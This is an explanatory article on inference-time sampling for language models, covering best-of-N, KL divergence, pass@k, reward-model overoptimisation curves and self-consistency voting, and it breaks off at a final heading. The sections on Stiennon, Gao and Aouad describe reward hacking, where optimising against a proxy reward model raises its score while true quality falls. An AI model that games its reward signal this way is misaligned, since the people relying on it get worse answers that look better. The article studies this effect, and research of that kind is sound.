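# Inference-time sampling methods for language models: self-consistency, MCMC and best-of-N

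## What a language model samples from, and what a sampler can change

Inference-time sampling methods improve the output of a trained language model by using more computation when the model is run. They leave the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, unchanged. One simple method generates several answers to a question and keeps the one that a scoring program rates highest. Others pick the most common answer, or repeatedly revise a single answer in random steps. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups such methods under test-time scaling, where the weights stay fixed and the number of samples, search steps or tool calls grows.

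These methods can work because a language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a question, including right and wrong answers. Different ways of sampling from those probabilities produce different texts.

### From tokens to whole completions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, the network computes a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which gives a probability for every possible next token. To produce text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it, runs the network again, and repeats this until it draws a special end token. The resulting text is called a completion. For a mathematics problem, it usually consists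 of a reasoning trace, which is the intermediate working, followed by a final answer.

The probability of a whole completion $y$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make a completion with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Real completions run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so their probabilities are tiny, and programs add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

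Drawing one token at a time, usually called ancestral sampling, yields an exact sample from the distribution over whole texts. Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses this point in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* because the procedure looks so local. One pass through the network gives the probability of a completed text. Summing over all possible texts takes far more computation. With 50,000 tokens to choose from at each of 100 positions, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ possible texts, and much of the machinery in later methods is there to avoid such a sum.

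### Greedy decoding and temperature

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step instead of drawing one at random. It can miss the most probable completion because it ignores what follows each token. Suppose a completion can open with "So" (probability 0.6) or "Let" (0.4), and that "So" leads to ten equally likely continuations while "Let" leads to only one. Greedy decoding opens with "So" and produces a completion with probability 0.06, even though the completion that opens with "Let" has probability 0.4.

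The single most probable text is often poor. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of inference-time algorithms, recounts that when Stahlberg and Byrne ran an exact search on translation models in 2019, the most probable output was often the empty string. The survey gives the analogy of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, although a typical sequence is about half tails. High probability is therefore at best a rough guide to quality, and how good a guide depends on the task.

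Plain sampling has the opposite trouble. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens the chance of drawing at least one of them is then almost 1, and everything written afterwards builds on the bad token. Two common remedies change the next-token distribution before the draw. Top-p sampling discards the unlikely tail and keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to, typically, 0.90 or 0.95. Temperature, written $\tau$, reshapes the whole distribution:

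$$p_\tau(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\tau}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the right-hand side must still be divided by its total so that the probabilities sum to 1. At $\tau = 1$ the distribution is unchanged, and as $\tau$ approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. At $\tau = 0.5$, three tokens' probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

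Temperature adjusts the probabilities of one token at a time, regardless of what each token leads to, so using a low temperature is different from raising the probability of the whole completion to a power. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) bases its method on this difference.

### Base models, post-trained models and reward models

Pre-training, the first stage of training, fits the network to a very large body of text. The result is usually called a base model (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling deadline and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B,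 a post-trained model, responded to the same prompt with two sentences about Bush and his terms of office.

Post-training usually combines several steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good responses, and preference tuning shifts it toward responses that people like better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. A post-trained model still defines next-token probabilities, so every formula above applies to it unchanged. Partly for this reason, papers on sampling use "base model" or "reference model" loosely to mean whatever unmodified model a method starts from, which in alignment papers may already be instruction-tuned. The letter $p$ stands for this starting model's distribution.

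Much of preference tuning, and many sampling methods, depend on a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a completion and returns one number. Lambert describes the standard recipe. People compare two completions for the same prompt and choose one, and training fits the scores $r$ so that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Only the difference between two responses' reward-model scores affects the predicted preference. A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% predicted chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Reward-model variants for reasoning tasks learn from correct/incorrect labels instead of comparisons, and some score each step of the reasoning.

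Such a score is a proxy for the true reward, the quality people want, and the two can differ. For instance, raters often favour longer answers, so models tuned on their choices tend to write longer ones. When the score keeps rising while true quality falls, researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

### One prompt, six completions

In a small invented example for comparing the methods, a prompt contains an arithmetic problem whose correct answer is 12. The model can produce only six completions, and a flawed reward model scores them as follows.

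| Completion | Final answer | Probability under $p$ | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 12 (correct) | 0.15 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 (correct) | 0.15 | 1 |
| C3 | 12 (correct) | 0.15 | 1 |
| W1 | 15 | 0.30 | 0 |
| V1 | 9 | 0.125 | 0 |
| V2 | 9 | 0.125 | 2 |

The answer marginal is the total probability of a final answer, summed over every reasoning trace that leads to it. Here the marginals are 0.45 for 12, 0.30 for 15 and 0.25 for 9. The most probable answer, 12, is correct, but the most probable single completion, W1, is wrong, because the probability of 12 is split among three derivations while 15 has only one. The reward model correctly ranks the correct traces above W1 and V1, but it overrates V2, which might be a long, tidy derivation with an error in the middle.

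One plain sample is correct 45% of the time and has an average score of 0.70. Always returning V2 would raise the average score to 2 but cut accuracy to zero. The table gives the probabilities of whole completions but not how they split into tokens, so we can't tell from it what a low temperature would do in this case.

### How far a method moves, and how often it could succeed

Any sampling method turns $p$ into some new distribution $q$ over outputs. The standard measure of how far $q$ has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

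$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

This is the average, over the outputs of $q$, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. In the example, a perfect method that returned C1, C2 and C3 with probability one third each would make each of them 2.22 times likelier, a divergence of $\log 2.22 \approx 0.80$. Always returning V2 would make that completion eight times likelier, a divergence of $\log 8 \approx 2.08$. The divergence measures how far the distribution has moved, not whether the outputs have improved, although a flawed score can do more damage when the move is large.

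The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If $p$ came first, the divergence for the V2 method would be infinite, because $p$ produces five completions that the method never returns. Pre-training minimises the divergence with the data first and the model second. Work on alignment and sampling mostly puts the modified distribution first and $p$ second, as in the formula above.

A different quantity measures what the model could achieve with ideal selection. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled completions is correct. In the example it equals $1 - 0.55^k$, which is 0.45 for one sample, about 0.91 for four and above 0.99 for ten. For a real model nobody knows the underlying probability, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated pass@k from a larger pool. They drew $n$ completions per problem, counted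 the $c$ correct ones, and computed

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ completions that contain no correct one. The simpler estimate $1-(1-c/n)^k$, which uses the observed success rate $c/n$, is too low on average. With two correct completions out of four and $k = 2$, it gives 0.75, while the unbiased formula gives 0.83.

Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a model tuned for writing code, on 164 programming problems with unit tests. With one sample per problem, it solved 37.7% of them. With 100 samples per problem, at least one sample passed the tests for 77.5%. The higher figure assumes an oracle, since the tests must be run to know which sample to keep. When the team instead kept the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, without using the tests, the rate was 44.5%. Better selection could therefore have raised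 the rate from 44.5% to as much as 77.5% with the same samples. In a similar experiment with the main Codex model, ranking by total log-probability could do slightly worse than choosing at random. Coverage, meaning how much probability the base model gives to good completions, determines how soon a correct sample appears, but a separate method is needed to identify it.

### Target, procedure and output rule

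*Score × Decoder* (Cheng, Lin and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three parts of a sampling method that descriptions often conflate: the distribution it is meant to draw from, the procedure that approximates that distribution, and the rule that turns samples into one output. The paper defines a target distribution by multiplying the base model's probability for each completion by a score. A Markov chain, which revises a single completion step by step, and a particle method, which grows many completions side by side, can both approximate this target. The output can then be one of the samples or the result of a vote on their final answers.

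In the six-completion case, changing the output rule can change the answer even when the target and the sampling procedure stay the same. With a hundred plain samples from $p$, a vote will very probably return 12, since 12 has the largest marginal. The reward model's top score among those samples will almost certainly belong to a copy of V2, so selecting by score returns 9.

The procedure can also fail to reach its target distribution. Methods such as Markov chains are guaranteed to reach their target only with unlimited steps, and real budgets are small. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that several published samplers stop well short of the distribution defined in their own equations. If so, improved accuracy from these samplers is not evidence that their targets were good. The base model also often has two roles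 that can be confused. It proposes candidate completions, and it supplies the probabilities that define the target. A low temperature or a truncated tail does no harm in the proposals as long as the method corrects for it, but the probabilities that define the target have to stay at temperature 1, as Cheng and colleagues point out.

Some methods don't specify a target distribution. Best-of-N, for example, samples N completions and returns the one with the highest score, so we have to derive the distribution of its outputs from that procedure.

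### The order in which the methods appeared

Best-of-N selection with a learned reward model dates back to Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summarisation. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues used a learned verifier to rank candidate solutions to school mathematics problems. Self-consistency, the majority vote over final answers, followed in 2022. In the same year Korbak and colleagues showed that a common form of reinforcement learning, which maximises reward minus a penalty on KL divergence, has a specific target distribution. This target, now often called the tilted distribution, is the base distribution multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and renormalised.

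Researchers then turned to older statistical tools to sample from such targets without training. In 2023, Lew and colleagues built a system for controlled generation using sequential Monte Carlo, a particle method, and in 2024 Zhao and colleagues added learned estimates of future reward. Also in 2024, Faria and colleagues applied Metropolis–Hastings, a Markov-chain method that proposes changes and accepts or rejects them, to translation. In October 2025, Karan and Du removed the external reward and targeted a sharpened version of the base model's distribution. Faster samplers for that target came out in 2026, including the particle method in *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* in May. Talwar and colleagues published their critique that October.

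## Best-of-N: keeping the completion a reward model scores highest, from 2020

Best-of-N turns extra samples into a better output by choosing among them. For a prompt $x$ it has three steps:

1. Draw $N$ completions $y_1,\dots,y_N$ independently from the base model $p$.
2. Compute the reward model's score $r(x,y_i)$ for each one.
3. Return the completion with the highest score, choosing at random if several tie.

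Best-of-$N$ requires $N$ generations and $N$ scorings per prompt, all of which can run in parallel. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score leaves the output unchanged. Some papers call the method rejection sampling or reranking.

### Summaries, web answers and school mathematics

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used best-of-N mainly to test scoring methods. They compared reward models trained on people's comparisons of Reddit post summaries with ROUGE, an older automatic metric based on word overlap with a reference summary. For each post, they sampled up to 2,048 summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model, kept the one each method ranked highest, and asked people to judge the results. Selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and its best summaries were clearly worse than the reward models' best.

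The team mainly used reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to raise the reward model's score. This also led to overoptimisation. People liked the summaries more after light training, but their approval fell with heavier training, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, used best-of-N in a question-answering system. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models to search the web by imitating human demonstrations, then trained reward models on about 16,000 comparisons between answers. With the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model produced answers that people preferred 58% of the time, and combining the two methods added little to best-of-64 alone. Nakano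 and colleagues suggested that best-of-64 did better partly because 64 attempts let the system visit many more websites and judge what it found with hindsight. They also suggested that the reward model may have been harder to exploit by selection than by reinforcement learning, because it had learned mostly from answers by imitation-trained and best-of-N models.

They also asked how to spend a fixed inference budget, since a smaller model leaves room for more samples. A moderate amount of sampling was usually best. The efficient combinations included 4 samples from a 760-million-parameter model, 16 from a 13-billion-parameter model and 64 from the largest model.

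In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) scored solutions by correctness instead of human preference. They collected 8,500 school word problems, fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to solve them, and sampled 100 solutions for each training problem. They labelled a solution correct if its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was flawed. They then used these labels to train a verifier, a network that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Returning the solution the verifier scored highest out of 100 improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

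The gain depended on how often the samples included a correct solution. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned the generator for many passes over the data, its single best guess kept improving, but its 100 samples became less varied and less often included a correct one, so they stopped after two passes. With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy improved as the number of samples per problem increased to 400, then began to fall. They attributed the decline to wider searches eventually finding wrong solutions that the verifier rates very highly.

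### The distribution that selection produces

To derive the distribution of best-of-N's outputs, suppose first that scores are continuous, so that ties never happen. Give each completion a quantile $u$, the share of the base model's completions that score no higher. The quantile of one random sample is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of $N$ samples has a quantile below $u$ only if all $N$ samples do, which has probability $u^N$. Differentiating gives the density $N u^{N-1}$, and so, as Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write it,

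$$p_N(y \mid x) = N\,u(y)^{N-1}\,p(y \mid x)$$

With $N = 4$, the highest-scoring completions become four times as likely, a median one becomes half as likely, and one at the 63rd percentile stays about as likely as before. No completion ever becomes more than $N$ times as likely, so best-of-N rarely returns anything that the base model almost never writes.

Two standard formulas follow by integration. The win rate is the chance that the selected completion scores higher than a fresh sample from $p$. A completion at quantile $u$ beats a fresh sample with probability $u$, so the win rate is

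$$\int_0^1 u \cdot N u^{N-1}\,du = \frac{N}{N+1}$$

A symmetry argument gives the same result. Among $N+1$ independent samples each is equally likely to be the best, and $N$ of them belong to best-of-N. The KL divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of the reweighting factor:

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The first part of the logarithm contributes $\log N$. The second contributes $(N-1)$ times the average of $\log u$, and that average is $-1/N$. For $N = 4$, the win rate is 0.80 and the divergence is 0.64. For $N = 64$, they are 0.98 and 3.17, and at $N = 1{,}000$ the divergence is only 5.9. Increasing the divergence by one more unit takes about $e \approx 2.7$ times as many samples.

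The same reward model both selects the completion and measures the win rate here. The best of 64 WebGPT answers should beat a single answer about 98% of the time by that model's scores, but people preferred it 68% of the time. Ordinary disagreement among raters explains part of the difference, and the imperfect match between the scores and what raters wanted explains the rest.

### When the formulas overstate the change

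Language models produce discrete texts, and on some prompts a few of them hold most of the probability. For years, researchers treated $\log N - (N-1)/N$ as the exact divergence. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved that it is only an upper bound, and that $N/(N+1)$ is an upper bound on the win rate when ties count as half a win.

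Their exact distribution uses two cumulative probabilities. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a base sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If all scores differ, best-of-N returns $y$ with probability

$$F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

The first term is the chance that no sample scores higher than $y$, and the second removes the cases in which every sample scores lower. In the simplest example, a model gives two outputs with probability one half each, and the reward model scores one higher. As $N$ grows, best-of-N almost always returns the higher-scoring output, so its probability nearly doubles. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula grows without limit.

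The divergence formula's error depends on how often samples repeat. If no completion has probability above $\delta$, the formula is accurate when $N^2\delta$ is much smaller than 1, because duplicates are then rare. It is badly wrong once $N$ times the probability of the top-scoring completion is well above 1, because by then the sampler has probably found that completion and further samples change little. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B IT, an instruction-tuned Google model, on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found that the formula was already loose at about 20 samples. They proposed a better estimate that also uses the returned completion's probability under the base model.

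The correction is usually small for long, open-ended responses. Gui and colleagues argue that any particular long text is so improbable that the continuous formulas are nearly exact. Where the correction matters, it favours best-of-N, because the method stayed closer to the base model than published plots of reward against divergence suggest.

Beirami and colleagues also analysed a variant of best-of-N that keeps sampling until a completion reaches a fixed score. This variant raises the reward more for a given amount of computation, but best-of-N has a better win rate for a given divergence. Gui and colleagues found that, in the continuous case, an exponentially tilted distribution attains the highest possible win rate for a given divergence, and best-of-N comes within one percentage point of it.

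### Best-of-N on the six completions

In the six-completion example, V2 has the highest score, 2, and the wrong answer. The three correct completions score 1, and W1 and V1 score 0. Best-of-N returns V2 whenever at least one sample is V2. It returns the correct answer, 12, when no sample is V2 and at least one is correct. No sample is V2 with probability $0.875^N$, and all samples come from W1 and V1 with probability $0.425^N$, so

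$$P(\text{correct}) = 0.875^N - 0.425^N$$

At $N = 3$ this is 0.670 − 0.077 = 0.593, and at $N = 4$ it is 0.586 − 0.033 = 0.554. The average score is $2 - 0.875^N - 0.425^N$.

| $N$ | Chance of the correct answer | Chance of V2 | Average score | Exact KL divergence | $\log N - (N-1)/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.125 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.593 | 0.330 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.554 | 0.414 | 1.38 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
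| 8 | 0.343 | 0.656 | 1.66 | 0.99 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.118 | 0.882 | 1.88 | 1.57 | 1.84 |

The score rises at every step, but accuracy peaks at three samples and by sixteen is far below that of a single sample. The first few samples help because they quickly reduce the chance of having drawn only W1 and V1. Almost all of that benefit has been gained by $N = 4$, but every further sample is another chance to draw V2. A scorer that ranked V2 last would have matched pass@k, with an accuracy of 0.83 at three samples and nearly 1 at sixteen.

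V2 is unrealistically common. If the overrated completions had a total probability of 0.1% instead of 12.5%, finding one would take about a thousand draws on average, and the decline would start much later. This would fit Cobbe and colleagues' finding that accuracy kept rising up to 400 samples.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall systematically. Plotting true quality at many levels of optimisation would take an enormous number of human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the one it scored higher in each pair. They held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models on the rest. They then selected or trained against a proxy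 and used the gold model to check whether the responses had really improved.

The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the model that generated the responses usually had 1.2 billion. All were GPT-3-style models, and the prompts were everyday instructions. The team set the starting model's average gold score to 0 and measured gains in standard deviations of the gold score.

They plotted the gold score against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N the curve that fitted was

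$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial slope and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which is a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples. The score would return to zero at $d = 5$, which takes roughly 200 billion samples. Best-of-N at ordinary sample counts therefore covers only the early part of such a curve.

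Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, a divergence of about 6. Only then did they run an experiment up to $N = 60{,}000$, a divergence of about 10, and the form predicted the result well. To get scores for every $N$ cheaply they used an estimator from Nakano and colleagues. It draws one pool of $m$ completions and sorts them by proxy score. The completion ranked $i$ from the bottom wins a random group of $N$ exactly when the other $N-1$ members rank below it, so its weight is

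$$\binom{i-1}{N-1} \Big/ \binom{m}{N}$$

Adding up the gold scores with these weights averages over every possible group of $N$ in the pool, much as the unbiased pass@k formula does.

Larger proxies gave higher and later peaks, and both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data helped, but the team found no clean law for the effect. The size of the response-writing model mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher score and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the two peaked at almost the same divergence.

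Gao and colleagues read the two coefficients as two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for lucky noise, and the true reward rises by only a fraction of the proxy's gain:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

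When the variances are equal, the fraction is one half. This kind of noise lowers the slope, so it belongs with $\alpha$, but it cannot make the true reward fall. The true reward falls only when errors concentrate among the highest-scoring completions, as with V2. The team attributed most of $\beta$ to such errors, which arise when selection reaches texts unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may learn from ordinary responses that longer is better and then favor absurdly long ones.

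### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning compared

For reinforcement learning the best-fitting curve had a logarithm in place of the second $d$:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The formula doesn't hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found in 2020 that, at equal average reward, people judged summaries from the two methods about equally good, but the trained model had moved further from its starting point.

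Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a good scale for one method but a poor one for comparing methods. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without affecting either score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Larger divergence under reinforcement learning therefore doesn't show that it wastes effort or that best-of-N is safer. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but it reached a higher gold peak.

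They also tried penalizing divergence from the starting model, the usual safeguard in reinforcement learning. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

### Later tests of the curves

Gao and colleagues used the gold model as a convenient substitute for people, and they listed its limitations. Two reward models may share errors that people don't make, and a gold model can't show where raters' choices differ from what they really want. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found the same rise and fall with human judges, though for reinforcement learning and with far fewer measurements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) also reports a rise and fall for methods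 that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with current models and added the missing scaling law for data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested best-of-N up to $N = 8{,}192$ on 128 new prompts.

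Their theory treats the true rewards of different completions as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ such draws exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. Since the divergence of best-of-N grows like $\log N$, this accounts for the rise with its square root. Preference data adds a second limit. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ completions and carries no information about the others. If a fraction $s$ of the compared completions could answer the current prompt, and $K$ is the divergence allowed, the gain in true reward obeys

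$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2sM)\}}$$

Past a certain point, then, a larger $N$ can't help without more comparisons. Adding comparisons also helps slowly, since increasing their number $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

The experiments broadly agreed. For each amount of data, Aouad and colleagues took the highest gold score that any $N$ achieved. With the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$ itself. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ did. The evidence is therefore stronger for slow growth than for the square root. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so adding comparisons also added prompts, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The pattern was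 the same when the team replaced best-of-N with exponential tilting.

The theory explains why true reward rises and then levels off as selection gets stronger, but not why it falls after the peak. Its proofs assume a proxy that estimates each completion's true reward as well as the data allow, and stronger selection with such a proxy never lowers the expected true reward. Trained reward models make systematic errors in their highest scores, and these errors cause the decline.

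## Self-consistency: voting on final answers, from 2022

Best-of-N needs a scorer, and its results are only as good as that scorer. Self-consistency does without one and relies on agreement between samples. It assumes that a model reaches the right answer more often than it reaches any particular wrong one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave the procedure:

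1. Sample $N$ completions from the model at a temperature above zero.
2. Read off the final answer from each one, for instance the number after the words "The answer is".
3. Return the answer that occurs most often.

Many papers call this majority voting, although the winner needs only more votes than any other answer, not more than half.

### Why the reasoning traces drop out

Two correct solutions to a problem rarely share their wording, so counting whole completions would turn up almost no repeats. Wang and colleagues instead counted final answers, regardless of the reasoning trace that led to each one. An answer's share of the votes therefore estimates its marginal probability, which is its total probability across all traces. The researchers expected correct reasoning to agree on an answer more than faulty reasoning does, because mistakes can lead to many different answers.

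The baseline was greedy decoding with the same prompts, which contained a few worked examples. On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of school math word problems, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% without any training. PaLM's greedy score already matched the best earlier result, 55% from a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a trained verifier. The much weaker UL2-20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%, since voting can do little for a model that seldom finds the right answer.

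The team also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model gave to the completion. With raw probabilities, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K was only 59.9%. The example with six completions may explain why. In the long run, each completion appears in proportion to its probability and is then weighted by that probability, so an answer's total is the sum of its completions' squared probabilities. The totals are 0.0675 for 12, 0.09 for 15 and 0.031 for 9, and the wrong answer, 15, wins because all its probability is in a single completion. When the team adjusted the probabilities for length, the values were so close to each other that the weights hardly mattered, and accuracy was 74.1%, almost the same as for the plain vote.

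### What the vote converges to, and how fast

As $N$ grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its marginal probability, so the vote settles on the model's most probable answer whether or not it is right. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, proved that expected accuracy over a set of problems converges exponentially in $N$ to the fraction of problems on which the most probable answer is correct. Unlimited voting is in effect the extreme case of sharpening the answer marginal. Later methods use partial sharpening.

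The speed depends on the margin $\Delta$, which is the marginal of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival. Suppose each sample adds 1 to a tally if it gives the correct answer, subtracts 1 if it gives the rival, and otherwise changes nothing. The tally grows by $\Delta$ per sample on average, and the rival draws level only if the total is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent bounded quantities, then gives

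$$P(\text{rival ties or leads}) \le e^{-N\Delta^2/2}$$

Pushing the probability of a wrong vote below $\delta$ takes $N = 2\log(1/\delta)/\Delta^2$ samples, the number given in a theorem by Huang, Li and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, also proves that the order $1/\Delta^2$ is unavoidable in the worst case. The correct answer's expected lead grows like $N\Delta$ while random fluctuations grow like $\sqrt{N}$, so the lead stands out only once $N$ is well above $1/\Delta^2$. A margin of $\Delta = 0.01$ can therefore require tens of thousands of votes.

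In the same analysis, best-of-N needs only about $1/\Delta$ samples, because one correct sample is enough and the correct answer has a probability of at least $\Delta$. Halving the margin quadruples the number of samples needed for voting but only doubles the number needed for best-of-N. This comparison assumes a scorer that ranks the correct answer above every other. Huang and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that the answer marginal would be such a scorer whenever $\Delta$ is positive. In practice, the marginal can't be read directly from the model, and the purpose of voting is to estimate it. The theorem therefore shows how much a reliable scorer would help, not that best-of-N with a real reward model beats voting.

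In the running example, $\Delta = 0.45 - 0.30 = 0.15$. A majority vote over three samples returns 12 if at least two are correct, which has probability 0.425. All three answers differ with probability 0.2025, and a random tie-break then picks 12 a third of the time, which adds 0.0675. The total probability of returning 12 is therefore 0.493.

| $N$ | Majority vote | Best-of-N, flawed reward model | Best-of-N, perfect scorer |
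|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.493 | 0.593 | 0.834 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.499 | 0.950 |
| 100 | about 0.95 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |

Voting improves slowly at first, but by the fifth sample it is more accurate than the flawed reward model. Its accuracy approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. If the marginals of 12 and 15 were swapped, accuracy would instead fall from 0.30 with one sample towards zero.

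The outcome of a vote depends on both how often the model is right and whether its wrong answers agree. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which a program draws nine votes from 20 stored responses, eight of which are correct. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. The paper's results also suggest that most of the benefit comes from the first several votes. For four configurations of recent reasoning models on SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level questions, going from 9 votes to 17 raised average accuracy by only 0.19 to 0.56 percentage points.

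Temperature changes the marginal probabilities of the final answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, found that raising the temperature made single samples less accurate but generally improved the answer that a very large vote settled on, with the best results often near a temperature of 1. Small votes did better at lower temperatures, where the leading answer stands out after fewer samples.

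### Adding a reward model to the vote

Weighted majority voting combines voting with scoring. Each sample contributes its reward-model score instead of a single vote, and the answer with the largest total wins. Wu and colleagues proved that this also converges, to the answer with the largest sum of probability times score. In the six-completion example, 12 gets 0.45 × 1 = 0.45, 15 gets 0, and 9 gets 0.125 × 2 = 0.25. Weighted voting therefore converges to the correct answer, 12, while best-of-N with the same scores converges to V2.

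In their experiments on mathematics problems, weighted voting consistently beat plain voting. They argue informally that weighted voting has the higher limit as long as the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average. That condition does not guarantee that the correct answer wins on a single problem. If V2's score were 4 instead of 2, wrong completions would still average only 0.91 against 1 for correct ones, but the total for 9 would be 0.50 and it would win. A single badly overrated completion is less harmful in weighted voting than in best-of-N, but it can still decide the result.

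### Voting against self-criticism at equal cost

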